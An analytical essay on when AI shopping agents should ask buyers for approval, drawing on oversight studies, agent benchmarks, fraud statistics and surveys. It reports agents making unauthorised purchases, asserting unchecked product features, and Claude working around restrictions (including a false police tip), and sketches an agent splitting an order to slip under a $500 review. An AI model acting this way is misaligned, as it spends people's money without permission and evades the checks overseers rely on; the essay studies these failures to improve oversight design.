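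UK banks already make an independent comparison for many transfers, called Confirmation of Payee. The bank checks the name the payer typed against the name on the receiving account and warns her if they don't match. This gives her a fact that the fraudster doesn't control, though a fraudster on the phone may persuade her to ignore the warning. The check also can't show whether the payment is a good idea, or whether a genuine shop is about to send the wrong bicycle.

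Reducing the number of prompts is also promising, given how quickly Anthropic's testers got worse, but it isn't enough by itself. Yan's rule-setting group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still blocked fewer unrequested actions. Asking people about something worth deciding probably helps more. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan gives them something to disagree with, although plans may also need changes more often.

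People may catch more errors if they find out what they missed. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of subtle errors the participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. A wallet could likewise tell a buyer that an order she approved last month differed from her request. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. A shopper could then give a final-sale item more attention than one with free returns.

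Software can take over some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer trained to recognise dangerous commands might not catch an order for a frame that is too large for the buyer.

### What each position can claim

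Supporters of exception-based escalation can cite the decline in attention over a session as a reason to interrupt people rarely. This decline also counts against the click that UCP normally requires on every order, because people learn to give such routine approval automatically.

Advance authorisation spares the buyer the repeated approvals that wear down attention, but how well it works depends on how carefully she reads the mandate before signing. Anthropic's figures for plans suggest that people may engage with this kind of document. But in the three *Plan-Then-Execute* tasks with flawed plans, no more than 27% of any group judged correctly whether they could trust the plan. Yan also found that many people don't want to commit themselves beforehand. If buyers choose "ask me" whenever they can, advance authorisation turns back into a series of approvals.

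The evidence is least favorable to standing roles that depend on compulsory approvals. HEM's fatigue rule addresses the right problem, but a rest period doesn't give the person better information. The evidence is more favorable to designs that let people step in without being asked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Approval rates measure little of this oversight. But a developer who interrupts an agent is usually sitting in front of it, whereas a shopping agent is meant to free the buyer to do something else.

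### An experiment with real orders

Researchers could test whether approval catches errors in purchases by applying Anthropic's method to real shopping. For several months, volunteers would use an agent to make their ordinary purchases with their own money. Each person's fifty or so orders would include one with a planted error, such as a wrong size, a duplicate item or a late delivery date. If the volunteer didn't stop the faulty order, the researchers would cancel it before it shipped.

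One group would approve each order based on the agent's summary. A second would see the shop's signed order beside their original request, with the differences marked. A third would sign mandates and receive no further prompts, so only the merchant's and credential provider's checks could stop an error. A fourth would sign the same mandates but also get a notice before dispatch and a cancel button, and the shop would have to honor any cancellation.

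Distinguishing a catch rate of 14% from one of 24% by the usual statistical standards would take about 240 people per group, or 960 in total, which is fewer than Anthropic recruited. Placing the error early for some people and late for others would also show how fast attention fades, though a precise measurement would need a larger sample. The researchers should count the good orders people refused as well as the bad ones they stopped, since a buyer who rejects everything would catch every error. They should also ask whether people would have kept the wrong item, since a buyer might be happy with a different helmet but couldn't ride a bicycle that doesn't fit.

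## Whether an agent can tell when to ask

A buyer can catch a wrong frame only if she sees the order. If a design brings people in only for exceptions, something has to recognise the exception first. In the bicycle order, that could be the merchant's rules, a check of the order against the buyer's mandate, or the agent's own judgement.

### Three detectors

The merchant's rules run in ordinary code, so a $620 order triggers the $500 review regardless of the agent's judgment. But merchants write these rules to complete their own forms and limit their own risk, so the rules miss errors that matter only to the buyer, such as the wrong frame size.

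The mandate check, like HEM's preset thresholds, works only if someone thought to set the limit and the order contains the figure to compare with it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that rates merchants' websites, opens with an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. AP2's signed, priced orders avoid this problem, but most agents still buy through ordinary web pages.

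Only the agent, using its own judgement, could notice a problem that nobody foresaw. Suppose a buyer's mandate allows any bicycle under $650, and the shop lists the $620 one as "medium" with no size chart. The order breaks no rule or limit. A careful human assistant would ask the buyer before paying. An agent may assume that medium means 54 cm, and if it doesn't treat this as a guess, the buyer won't learn of the assumption until the bicycle arrives.

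### Mistakes that break no rule

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop called ACES, built to find out what influences an agent's choice. The shop shows the agent eight products in a grid, with randomly varied prices, ratings and positions. The newest models of the time made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or to choose a particular colour or brand.

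The same models did worse when they had to notice a difference themselves. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o chose a lower-rated listing 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. GPT-4.1 also missed a slightly cheaper listing in about 9% of trials. If the bicycle buyer's agent pays $620 for a bicycle that the same page also offers at $614, the order is within her limit and no check will stop it.

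At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants and contractors. They score each purchase as

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price. If comparable bicycles cost $640 on average, the right one at $620 earns 2 × 640 − 620 = $660. The wrong frame at the same price loses $620, almost as much as one good purchase earns.

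Given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer never reaches a point where it would doubt its choice and ask a person. Bansal and colleagues see these results as a reason for agents to assist people rather than replace them, particularly in high-stakes transactions.

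These models are old, and Allouah and colleagues found that errors declined with newer releases, so the 2025 rates don't describe current products. Later studies are more useful for the kinds of mistakes they record. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), agents filled the cart exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials, but they ran on open-weight models, including some fairly small ones. *Shopping Companion* (2026) classifies 69 failed GPT-5 runs. In 27 of them, the agent asserted a product feature it had never checked, such as "pet-safe", an error that a spending limit can't catch. It usually did so because the product title suggested the feature.

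In *ShopSimulator* (2026), nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at the "buy" step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had said no. Asking the shopper to confirm, or heeding the refusal, would have prevented these errors.

More recent models make mistakes on the merchant's side too, and these need not produce an error message. *StoreBench* (2026) tests models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents running a simulated online store. In 178 of 693 trials (26%), the agent restocked too little or too late and ran out of goods. In 60 trials, it never placed a purchase order. Agents also refunded customers less than the full amount, so a buyer with a bent wheel could receive $300 instead of $620. The customer would refuse the partial refund, the return would pass its deadline, and the store would pay a fine, which cost more than a full refund.

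### Buying when a person would have asked

An agent can find the right product and still be wrong to buy it without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this in *Preference Is Not Permission* with 16 models and 270 cases of clothes shopping and hotel booking. Each case involves a shopper with a known concern, such as shoes that run narrow. In the most favourable version, the product suits her, the description settles her concern, she can return it, and the price is normal. Other versions make one or two of these conditions worse. Fifteen people acted as the shopper and chose whether the agent should buy, ask first or leave the item alone.

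The models were told in their standard instructions that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions. When the person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 87% (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B) of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 51% of the time. The models chose to ask in about 4% of cases, while people wanted them to ask in half of them.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the instructions pushed the models towards buying and the fifteen people often disagreed with each other. Even in the most favourable version, 37 of their 63 answers did not permit an automatic purchase, so a model could break the standard by buying a suitable, returnable item at a fair price.

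The results for poor information are harder to excuse. Models had to report whether the product description settled the shopper's concern. In 60% of the purchases they made on missing or conflicting information, they had reported the problem. In the bicycle order, such an agent would note that there is no size chart and pay anyway. A system that relies on the agent to report doubt could have caught these purchases, but only if it acted on the report and ignored the agent's decision to buy.

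Models bought items priced 20% above the shopper's stated limit only 0.4% of the time, and a mandate check would have caught those breaches anyway. They held back far less often from purchases the shopper couldn't undo. Under the most permissive instructions, they held back from only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms.

### Too few questions and too many

An agent that asked about everything would never buy without permission, so a fair test has to penalise needless questions as well as failures to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one request is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which answers only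 questions that address one of the gaps.

Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. Only four of its questions are useful, so its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%. The table inverts the published figures to show the two kinds of failure.

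| Model | Database gaps left unresolved | Database questions off target | Programming gaps left unresolved | Programming questions off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The GPT models mostly asked too few questions. Gemini asked many unhelpful questions on the database tasks, as did Claude on the programming tasks. The models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but the best model completed slightly under 40% when it had to ask for it.

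Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent could hardly ever succeed without asking. Ordinary shopping is much less demanding, and a bicycle order may have no missing details. The models tested date from early 2026 and have since had successors. But the benchmark shows how difficult it is to get the questions right, even for models that can do the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request, because many gaps become apparent only during the work. With advance authorisation, a buyer may sign a mandate and leave before the agent has opened any product pages, so the agent would discover the missing size chart after she had gone.

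*DelegationBench* (2026) compares what models do with what they judge to be right. Three computer science students labelled its 156 scenarios. When assessing proposed actions, every model tested judged that permission was needed more often than it stopped to ask while carrying out a task. A developer who asks a model "Should you check with the buyer first?" will therefore get an answer that is more cautious than the model's behaviour at the checkout. The scores also changed with the wording of the question.

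### How tau-bench scores a transfer

In tau-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. It can also transfer the customer to a human. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) explains that each task comes with a list of correct actions and the correct final state of the database.

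A transfer to a human doesn't change the customer's records, so its score depends on whether the records should have changed. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the policy requires a refusal and the records should stay as they are, so a transfer can pass. If the refund was due, a transfer fails, even if the human would have paid it a minute later.

The final state can reveal little about what an agent did. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The updated version, tau2-bench, also has many tasks in which refusal is correct, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Unless a task also requires particular words in the reply, a score based on the database can't distinguish a reasoned refusal from a sensible transfer or silence.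 It also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent could ask the customer ten of them and still pass.

This matters more once developers train on such tasks, as the reinforcement learning study did with the original tau-bench. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a refund is due and the agent has a 30% chance of processing it correctly. Trying earns 0.3 points on average, while transferring the customer earns nothing. A botched refund also earns nothing, so trying never scores worse than transferring.

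A penalty for mistakes would change this. Suppose a right action earns one point, a transfer earns none, and a wrong action loses c points. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which beats a transfer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of success is enough to justify acting, but with a penalty of four points, the agent should act only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

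The effect depends on the mix of tasks. In retail, where doing nothing rarely passes, training would favour action. In the airline tasks, an agent could learn to do too little. This is an inference from how the tasks are scored, not a measured change in agents' behaviour. A developer can correct for the effect by rewarding individual steps. In an example from the reinforcement learning study, looking up information earns 0.3 points. A well-chosen question could earn points in the same way.

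### Working around an obstacle

Exception-based escalation assumes that a blocked agent stops. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or reaching restricted data. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviour was "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

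In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them more than two months later. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that current agents sometimes behave this way, but not how often a shopping agent would.

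A persistent agent buying the bicycle might respond to the $500 review by looking for another way to complete the order. Under UCP, the merchant's system holds the order, so the agent can't declare the review finished. On an ordinary website, though, it might split the purchase into a frame and a set of wheels, each under $500, and nobody would see the exception. HEM's rule about repeated attempts might not help, since the agent would be trying something new each time.

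### Making the agent ask

Supporters of exception-based escalation can reasonably reply that models improve and that developers can train them to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using their Ask-F1 score as the reward. The model got better at both asking and completing tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. If agents ask too little because their training rewards guessing, better training should help.

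The other reply is that nobody has to rely on the agent's discretion. A developer can write "ask before any final-sale purchase" into the agent's instructions or, better, into code outside the agent. Shimizu and colleagues tested the weaker option, instructions, by giving each model a short written policy based on one person's earlier answers. Unauthorised purchases fell for all 16 models, but the models still made them in 11% to 48% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase. With the policy, the models asked in 32% of cases, up from 4%, but they also missed 36% of the purchases the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

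The stronger version, which worked better, used a separate, cheaper model to check before each purchase whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the system asked a question instead of buying. This stopped every purchase based on weak information, whereas relying on the buying agent's own report would have stopped only 60%. Under the most permissive instructions, the check led to 181 questions, while asking about every purchase would have led to 657.

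This check is promising because it applies a general test to each order, so nobody has to predict specific problems such as a missing size chart. But it covers only product information, not returns or suspicious sellers. The researchers also created the weak cases by removing or contradicting information, and those flaws may be easier to spot than a misleading page in a real shop.

A rule for when to ask also has to suit the person. After training on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, Shimizu and colleagues' model could predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median accuracy of 79%. A model trained on other people's answers was less accurate. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, the model needed separate training for clothes and hotels. A buyer could therefore answer forty sample questions about clothes, still have an agent that misjudged one purchase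 in five, and have to answer a new set of questions before it could buy bicycles.

### Evidence that would settle it

An agent's own judgement would be enough for a type of purchase if a person's approval caught no further errors. An agent could meet this standard without being perfect, since people miss most of the errors that researchers plant. It would have to meet the standard on orders it actually places, because *DelegationBench* found that models ask less often when they act than when they judge.

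The test orders should include problems that neither the merchant's rules nor the mandate covers, and the developers shouldn't know about these problems in advance. The orders should also include obstacles such as the $500 review, to see whether the agent stops or finds a way around them. Researchers would count needless questions as well as bad purchases, and would judge the agent's questions by each buyer's own view of what it should have asked.

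Many test orders are needed to show that an agent rarely makes unauthorised purchases. If it makes none in n independent orders, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 orders without a failure. The developer would also have to repeat the test after each significant change to the model. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row.

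## What a human step costs and when it pays

Until agents pass a test like that, designers have to decide how often to bring in the buyer. Each interruption takes her time, and the merchant may lose the sale if she gives up. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from card payments, because banks have spent years interrupting online shoppers with identity checks.

### Sales lost at the bank's prompt

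In February 2026, 58.5% of the 3-D Secure payments covered by Broadcom's *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* (2026) went through without a prompt. Banks prompted the buyer in another 39.1%, and 79.5% of those prompts were completed successfully, so about 8% of all the payments failed at the prompt. Some of these attempts came from thieves, whom the prompt should stop, so genuine buyers account for less than 8%.

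Forter's *PSD2* (2026), a report on the effects of the EU's payment services directive, estimates that one in six genuine European customers fail or abandon 3-D Secure checks, rising to one in four in Germany and Austria. Forter, which sells fraud-prevention tools, attributes €57 billion in lost European sales to these checks and puts the lost revenue at 13 times the cost of fraud.

That comparison overstates the problem. A shop that loses a €620 sale loses only its profit on the bicycle, and some buyers try again with another card or buy from a different shop. The fraud figure also excludes the losses that the checks prevented by stopping many thieves.

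Habit also affects whether shoppers complete an authentication challenge. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* reports that the UK has the highest challenge success rate among the markets that regulate authentication. It also says that French cardholders are more likely to complete a challenge because they have used cards with a PIN for much longer than people in many other countries. When Japan made 3-D Secure compulsory in April 2025, 60% of payments still went through without a prompt and 93% of purchases succeeded overall, according to Stripe figures cited by Germain UX (2025). Disputes fell by 30% over the year. Shoppers may likewise get used to approving an agent's orders, in which case early abandonment figures would overstate the sales lost in the long term.

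Long checkouts lose buyers as well, but the figures are cruder. ITWeb cites an estimate from Entersekt, an authentication company, that shoppers abandon around 70% of online carts worldwide and about 84% in South Africa. Entersekt blames bank prompts for some of this. But people also fill carts to see the delivery charge or save items for later, so most of the 70% can't be attributed to any one step.

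### What strong authentication prevents

The best source on the benefits of a human step is the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Payment fraud there came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. Card fraud made up €1.3 billion of this, or 33 cents for every €1,000 spent by card.

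EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer must prove her identity in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint. Within the EEA, the fraud rate for card payments without this authentication was twice the rate for payments with it. For card payments to the rest of the world, where the law may not require it, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

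In the same statistics, card fraud was about 17 times as high when the other payment provider was outside the EEA as in domestic payments. Authentication can't explain all of that gap, because even authenticated payments to the rest of the world had much more fraud.

Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud in authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the types of payment involved. For instance, banks skip the check for transfers between a customer's own accounts, which thieves have little reason to target. The EBA (2025) also warned that fraudsters are manipulating genuine users into authenticating fraudulent payments. Such manipulation accounted for more than half of the value of transfer fraud in 2024.

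The statistics also break down online card payments by the reason nobody authenticated them. Several of these reasons resemble designs for agents, as the right-hand column suggests.

| Reason for skipping the check | Fraud per €1,000, second half of 2024 | Similar design for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is on the buyer's trusted list | €0.20 | A mandate that names the allowed shops |
| A risk analysis rated the payment as safe | €0.80 | Asking the buyer only about flagged orders |
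| The amount is small | €1.10 | Letting small purchases through |
| The merchant charges under an earlier mandate | €1.20 | A mandate for later purchases |
| The payment repeats | €1.30 | A monthly mandate |

The low figure for trusted payees is encouraging for mandates that name particular shops, since a thief can't easily redirect the money. But the figure has varied a lot, and was €1.90 in the second half of 2022. Payments that a risk analysis had rated as safe still had more fraud than card payments in general, partly because online payments have more fraud than payments in shops. So flagging helps decide whom to interrupt, but it lets some fraud through.

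A rough calculation shows why banks don't prompt everyone. Suppose a shop pays $500 for the bicycle, sells it for $620, and absorbs the loss if the buyer is a thief. Assume also that a prompt stops every thief but permanently drives away one genuine buyer in six. Each prompt to a genuine buyer then costs the shop an average of $20 in profit, and each prompt to a thief saves it $500. The prompt pays only if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, which is more than a hundred times the average card fraud rate in the EEA. That average would rise if thieves knew that nobody was checking, so the calculation supports prompting selectively rather than abolishing prompts.

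These figures concern stolen cards and deceived payers, not an honest agent's mistakes, which an identity check isn't designed to catch.

### What buyers say they want

Signicat, a Norwegian digital identity company, released a European survey shortly before Black Friday 2026. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents welcomed AI's help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms, but 69% were uncomfortable letting it make purchases for them. Only 19% would trust it with a small purchase, and 8% with an expensive one.

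商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same survey, presents 39% of respondents as wanting the final say over payments and 32% as wanting a way to interrupt or override the AI. But Signicat's question was about what would make people more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, rather than about payments. The respondents were 4,050 adults in nine countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year, so they may not be typical shoppers.

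American answers are similar but vary by age. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a SEON survey of 2,026 US adults, 68% of whom used an agent for a personal task at least once a week. Half of those surveyed were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. The share was 65% among Boomers and 34% among Millennials.

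The share of consumers who say they would let an agent buy without their approval depends heavily on how the question is worded. One in ten trust agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to an Accenture survey cited in Hale (2026), *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*. Croud (2026), a marketing agency, found that over half of UK consumers would let AI buy without approval in at least one category. Both results can be right, since someone may let an agent buy cat food but not a bicycle. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) reports that most consumers would let agents buy for them with the right guardrails, but fewer than four in ten would give an agent access to their saved payment details.

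Comparisons over time are less reliable. Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026) reports that 55% of 2,000 US and UK consumers surveyed by the fraud-prevention company Riskified in early 2026 weren't comfortable with agents buying for them. Forkast contrasts this with Riskified's previous survey, in which 70% expressed at least some comfort. But the earlier survey covered 5,400 people in a different set of countries, so the apparent drop in comfort may only reflect who answered.

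Many of these surveys come from companies that sell identity checks, fraud tools or payment services, and people don't always shop the way they say they will. Still, Signicat's respondents were more than twice as willing to delegate a small purchase as a large one, which suggests that how often an agent asks for approval should depend on the price.

### What companies have shipped

OpenAI tried to shorten the checkout first. On 29 September 2025 it announced Instant Checkout, which let US users buy directly through ChatGPT (Kahn, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid in the ChatGPT app, and the retailers handled delivery, returns and customer support (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026).

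The feature lasted about five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026. According to The Keyword, OpenAI said the feature wasn't as flexible as the company wanted. At most about a dozen merchants had gone live, and many shoppers preferred to pay on sites they knew, where their accounts and cards were already set up. OpenAI moved purchases into retailers' apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites.

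Sales were also poor. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the "buy" button's conversion rate at under 1%, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate was a third as high for purchases inside ChatGPT as for those that sent the buyer to Walmart's website.

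The Walmart comparison is evidence that removing a step doesn't always increase sales, but it doesn't show that approvals are harmless. Buyers still had to approve the order under Instant Checkout, so the comparison is mainly about where they approved it. The people who clicked through to Walmart's website may also have been more determined to buy.

Shopify still requires the approval but has since removed some of the shopper's other work. Its Shop MCP service, which went live on 13 October 2026, lets agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products, build a cart and open the checkout at the merchant's store. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reports that the agent can't place the order until the shopper approves the amount and the payment method. Shoppers can sign in to use their saved addresses and Shop Pay, or buy without signing in.

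Shopify's earlier service sent buyers to the merchant's website to pay, and many dropped out there. The new one is designed to reduce form-filling but keep the buyer's approval. This seems right, because typing an address takes time but gives the buyer no new reason to reconsider the purchase.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, also need the buyer's approval before they pay. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US subscribers to its Pro tier. The buyer reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The wallet replaces the card details with a token. The security check applies to each purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

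OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so it presumably regards these approvals as a starting point. On 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month tier (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). As more people use Dots for routine purchases, the time spent on approvals will grow, and so will the pressure to drop some of them.

### When a check pays for itself

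The calculation below compares asking the buyer about every order with asking only about orders that software has flagged as doubtful. It is the author's own illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the chance that the buyer catches the error when asked, L the loss from a wrong purchase and c the cost of asking her once. If the agent asks about every order, the average gain per order is

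pdL − c

The product pdL is the loss that the buyer prevents, and she pays c every time. For the other design, let r be the share of wrong orders that the software flags, and f the share of good orders that it flags by mistake. The average gain is then

rpdL − (rp + f(1 − p))c

The buyer can now stop only the errors the software flags, so the benefit shrinks by the factor r. The expression in brackets is the share of orders she has to check, including false alarms.

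Suppose one order in 50 is wrong (p = 0.02) and the buyer catches half of the wrong orders she checks (d = 0.5). Each check takes her three minutes, which costs $1 at $20 an hour. The software flags 60% of wrong orders (r = 0.6) and 5% of good ones (f = 0.05). If she checks only the flagged orders, she checks 6.1% of all orders.

| Loss from a wrong purchase | Gain from checking every order | Gain from checking flagged orders |
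|---|---|---|
| $620 | $5.20 | $3.66 |
| $200 | $1.00 | $1.14 |
| $0.05 | −$1.00 | −$0.06 |
| $620, but a tired buyer catches only 10% of errors | $0.24 | $0.68 |

With the original numbers, checking every order is better when the loss is above about $235. Between about $10 and $235, checking only flagged orders is better. Below about $10, even those checks cost more than they save.

Both designs lose money on five-cent transactions, such as small machine payments for data, so a spending limit suits these payments better. A spending limit also stops an agent from repeating a five-cent request 10,000 times and spending $500.

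If fatigue cuts the buyer's chance of catching an error from 50% to 10% in both designs, flagging becomes the better choice for the bicycle, even at $620. A drop that large is plausible, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. The buyer might also stay more attentive with flagging, because about one in five flagged orders is wrong in this example, compared with one in 50 of all orders.

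The gain from flagging depends on how many wrong orders the software finds. If it finds only 10% instead of 60%, the gain at $620 drops from $3.66 to $0.57 per order, while checking every order still gains $5.20. The rate could be that low if flagging relies on the agent to report its own doubts, since the models in the shopping tests seldom requested confirmation before buying. Better agents would favor flagging. With one wrong order in 500, checking every order loses 38 cents per order at $620, while flagging still gains 32 cents.

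The loss also depends on whether the buyer can return the item. If the shop takes the wrong bicycle back for a full refund, she may lose only $40 in postage and time. Checking every order would then lose 60 cents on average, and flagging would gain 18 cents. She has more reason to check a $200 final-sale jacket than a returnable $620 bicycle. A merchant that makes returns easy can likewise safely ask its customers fewer questions.

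A check can cost much more than $1 if it drives buyers away. Suppose one buyer in 20 abandons a good order when asked to approve it, and each lost order costs the buyer and the shop $60 together. This adds about $3 to the cost of each check. At $620, checking every order then gains $2.20 and flagging gains $3.48. Abandonment matters most for designs that ask about every order, so Shopify's attempt to make approval quicker is sensible.

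Advance authorisation spreads one decision over many purchases. If signing a mandate takes $3 of the buyer's time and covers twelve orders, the cost per order is 25 cents. If the signed limits exclude 30% of wrong orders, the mandate gains $3.47 per order at $620. That is slightly less than the gain from flagging with an alert buyer, but she has to be attentive only once, when she signs, rather than for all twelve orders.

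These designs can also work together. A mandate could exclude the obvious errors, software could flag doubtful orders among the rest, and the buyer could approve anything expensive that she can't return. Adding up the separate gains would overstate the benefit, since the buyer can't catch an error that the mandate has already blocked.

### What the sum leaves out

In the formulas, a check has value only when it stops an error. If the buyer would have approved the order anyway, her approval counts as a wasted dollar. But her approval also gives the agent permission to spend her money. An agent that spends $620 without that permission has wronged her even if she likes the bicycle, and making the agent more accurate doesn't change that. She can give permission in advance through a mandate, provided she understands what she is allowing.

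The formulas also leave out dignity. Suppose the shop's software refuses a refund for the bent wheel, and a member of staff listens to the buyer's complaint but reaches the same decision. The formulas would count the conversation only as a cost, but many people would still want it, because somebody heard their reasons and could have decided otherwise. This supports having a person who can respond, but it gives little support to sending the buyer a stream of prompts to approve as a formality.

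An average also doesn't show whether a loss can be reversed. A 1% chance of losing $620 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $6.20, but a buyer who needed that $620 for rent may lose her home. Some losses can't sensibly be measured in money, and a refund doesn't undo an allergic reaction to nut butter. For such purchases, a designer should require a check even if it costs more than it saves on average, and should take particular care over what the person checking sees, because the harm from a missed warning can't be corrected later.

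Finally, the sum combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The buyer spends time on the check, the merchant loses any sale she abandons, and who bears a fraud loss depends on how she paid. The EBA and ECB report that payment users in the EEA bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024, but about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers. A platform that earns a commission on every sale and never pays for a wrong one would set L close to zero and drop the check. If the buyer has to pay for the mistake herself, she would set L at the full $620 and keep the check.

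## Whether a person can be reached

A company that doesn't pay for a wrong order also has little reason to pay staff to fix it. Suppose the bicycle arrives with the bent wheel, the shop's chatbot refuses a refund, and the buyer asks for a person. UCP's `continue_url` opens a web page, and HEM's contact list helps only if someone on it is available. Whether anyone answers depends on staffing, which no protocol controls.

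### When giving up counts as a success

Companies often judge a support bot by its deflection rate, the share of conversations it handles without staff. Pan, in *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed*, points out that a customer who gives up waiting raises this rate, because no staff member dealt with her. The essay is a practitioner's argument and offers no data, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

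Pan imagines a bot that has 10,000 conversations a day and passes 500 of them (5%) to staff. If staff answer all 500, the deflection rate is 95%. If 300 of those customers give up before anyone replies, it rises to 98%. Removing the option to ask for a person would bring it to 100%. A manager can therefore meet a high deflection target by understaffing the queue or hiding that option.

The rate does measure something useful. A buyer who asks where her bicycle is and gets a correct tracking number doesn't need a person. But the rate counts her the same way as the buyer who gave up. Pan suggests also tracking how long customers wait for a person, how many escalations staff resolve, and how many customers have to get in touch again.

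He also lists four ways an escalation fails: nobody is responsible for the queue, nobody has set a response time, the staff member receives no background on the case, or the case keeps passing between staff and software. Better software can fix the missing background, but the other three need a manager to assign people and set deadlines.

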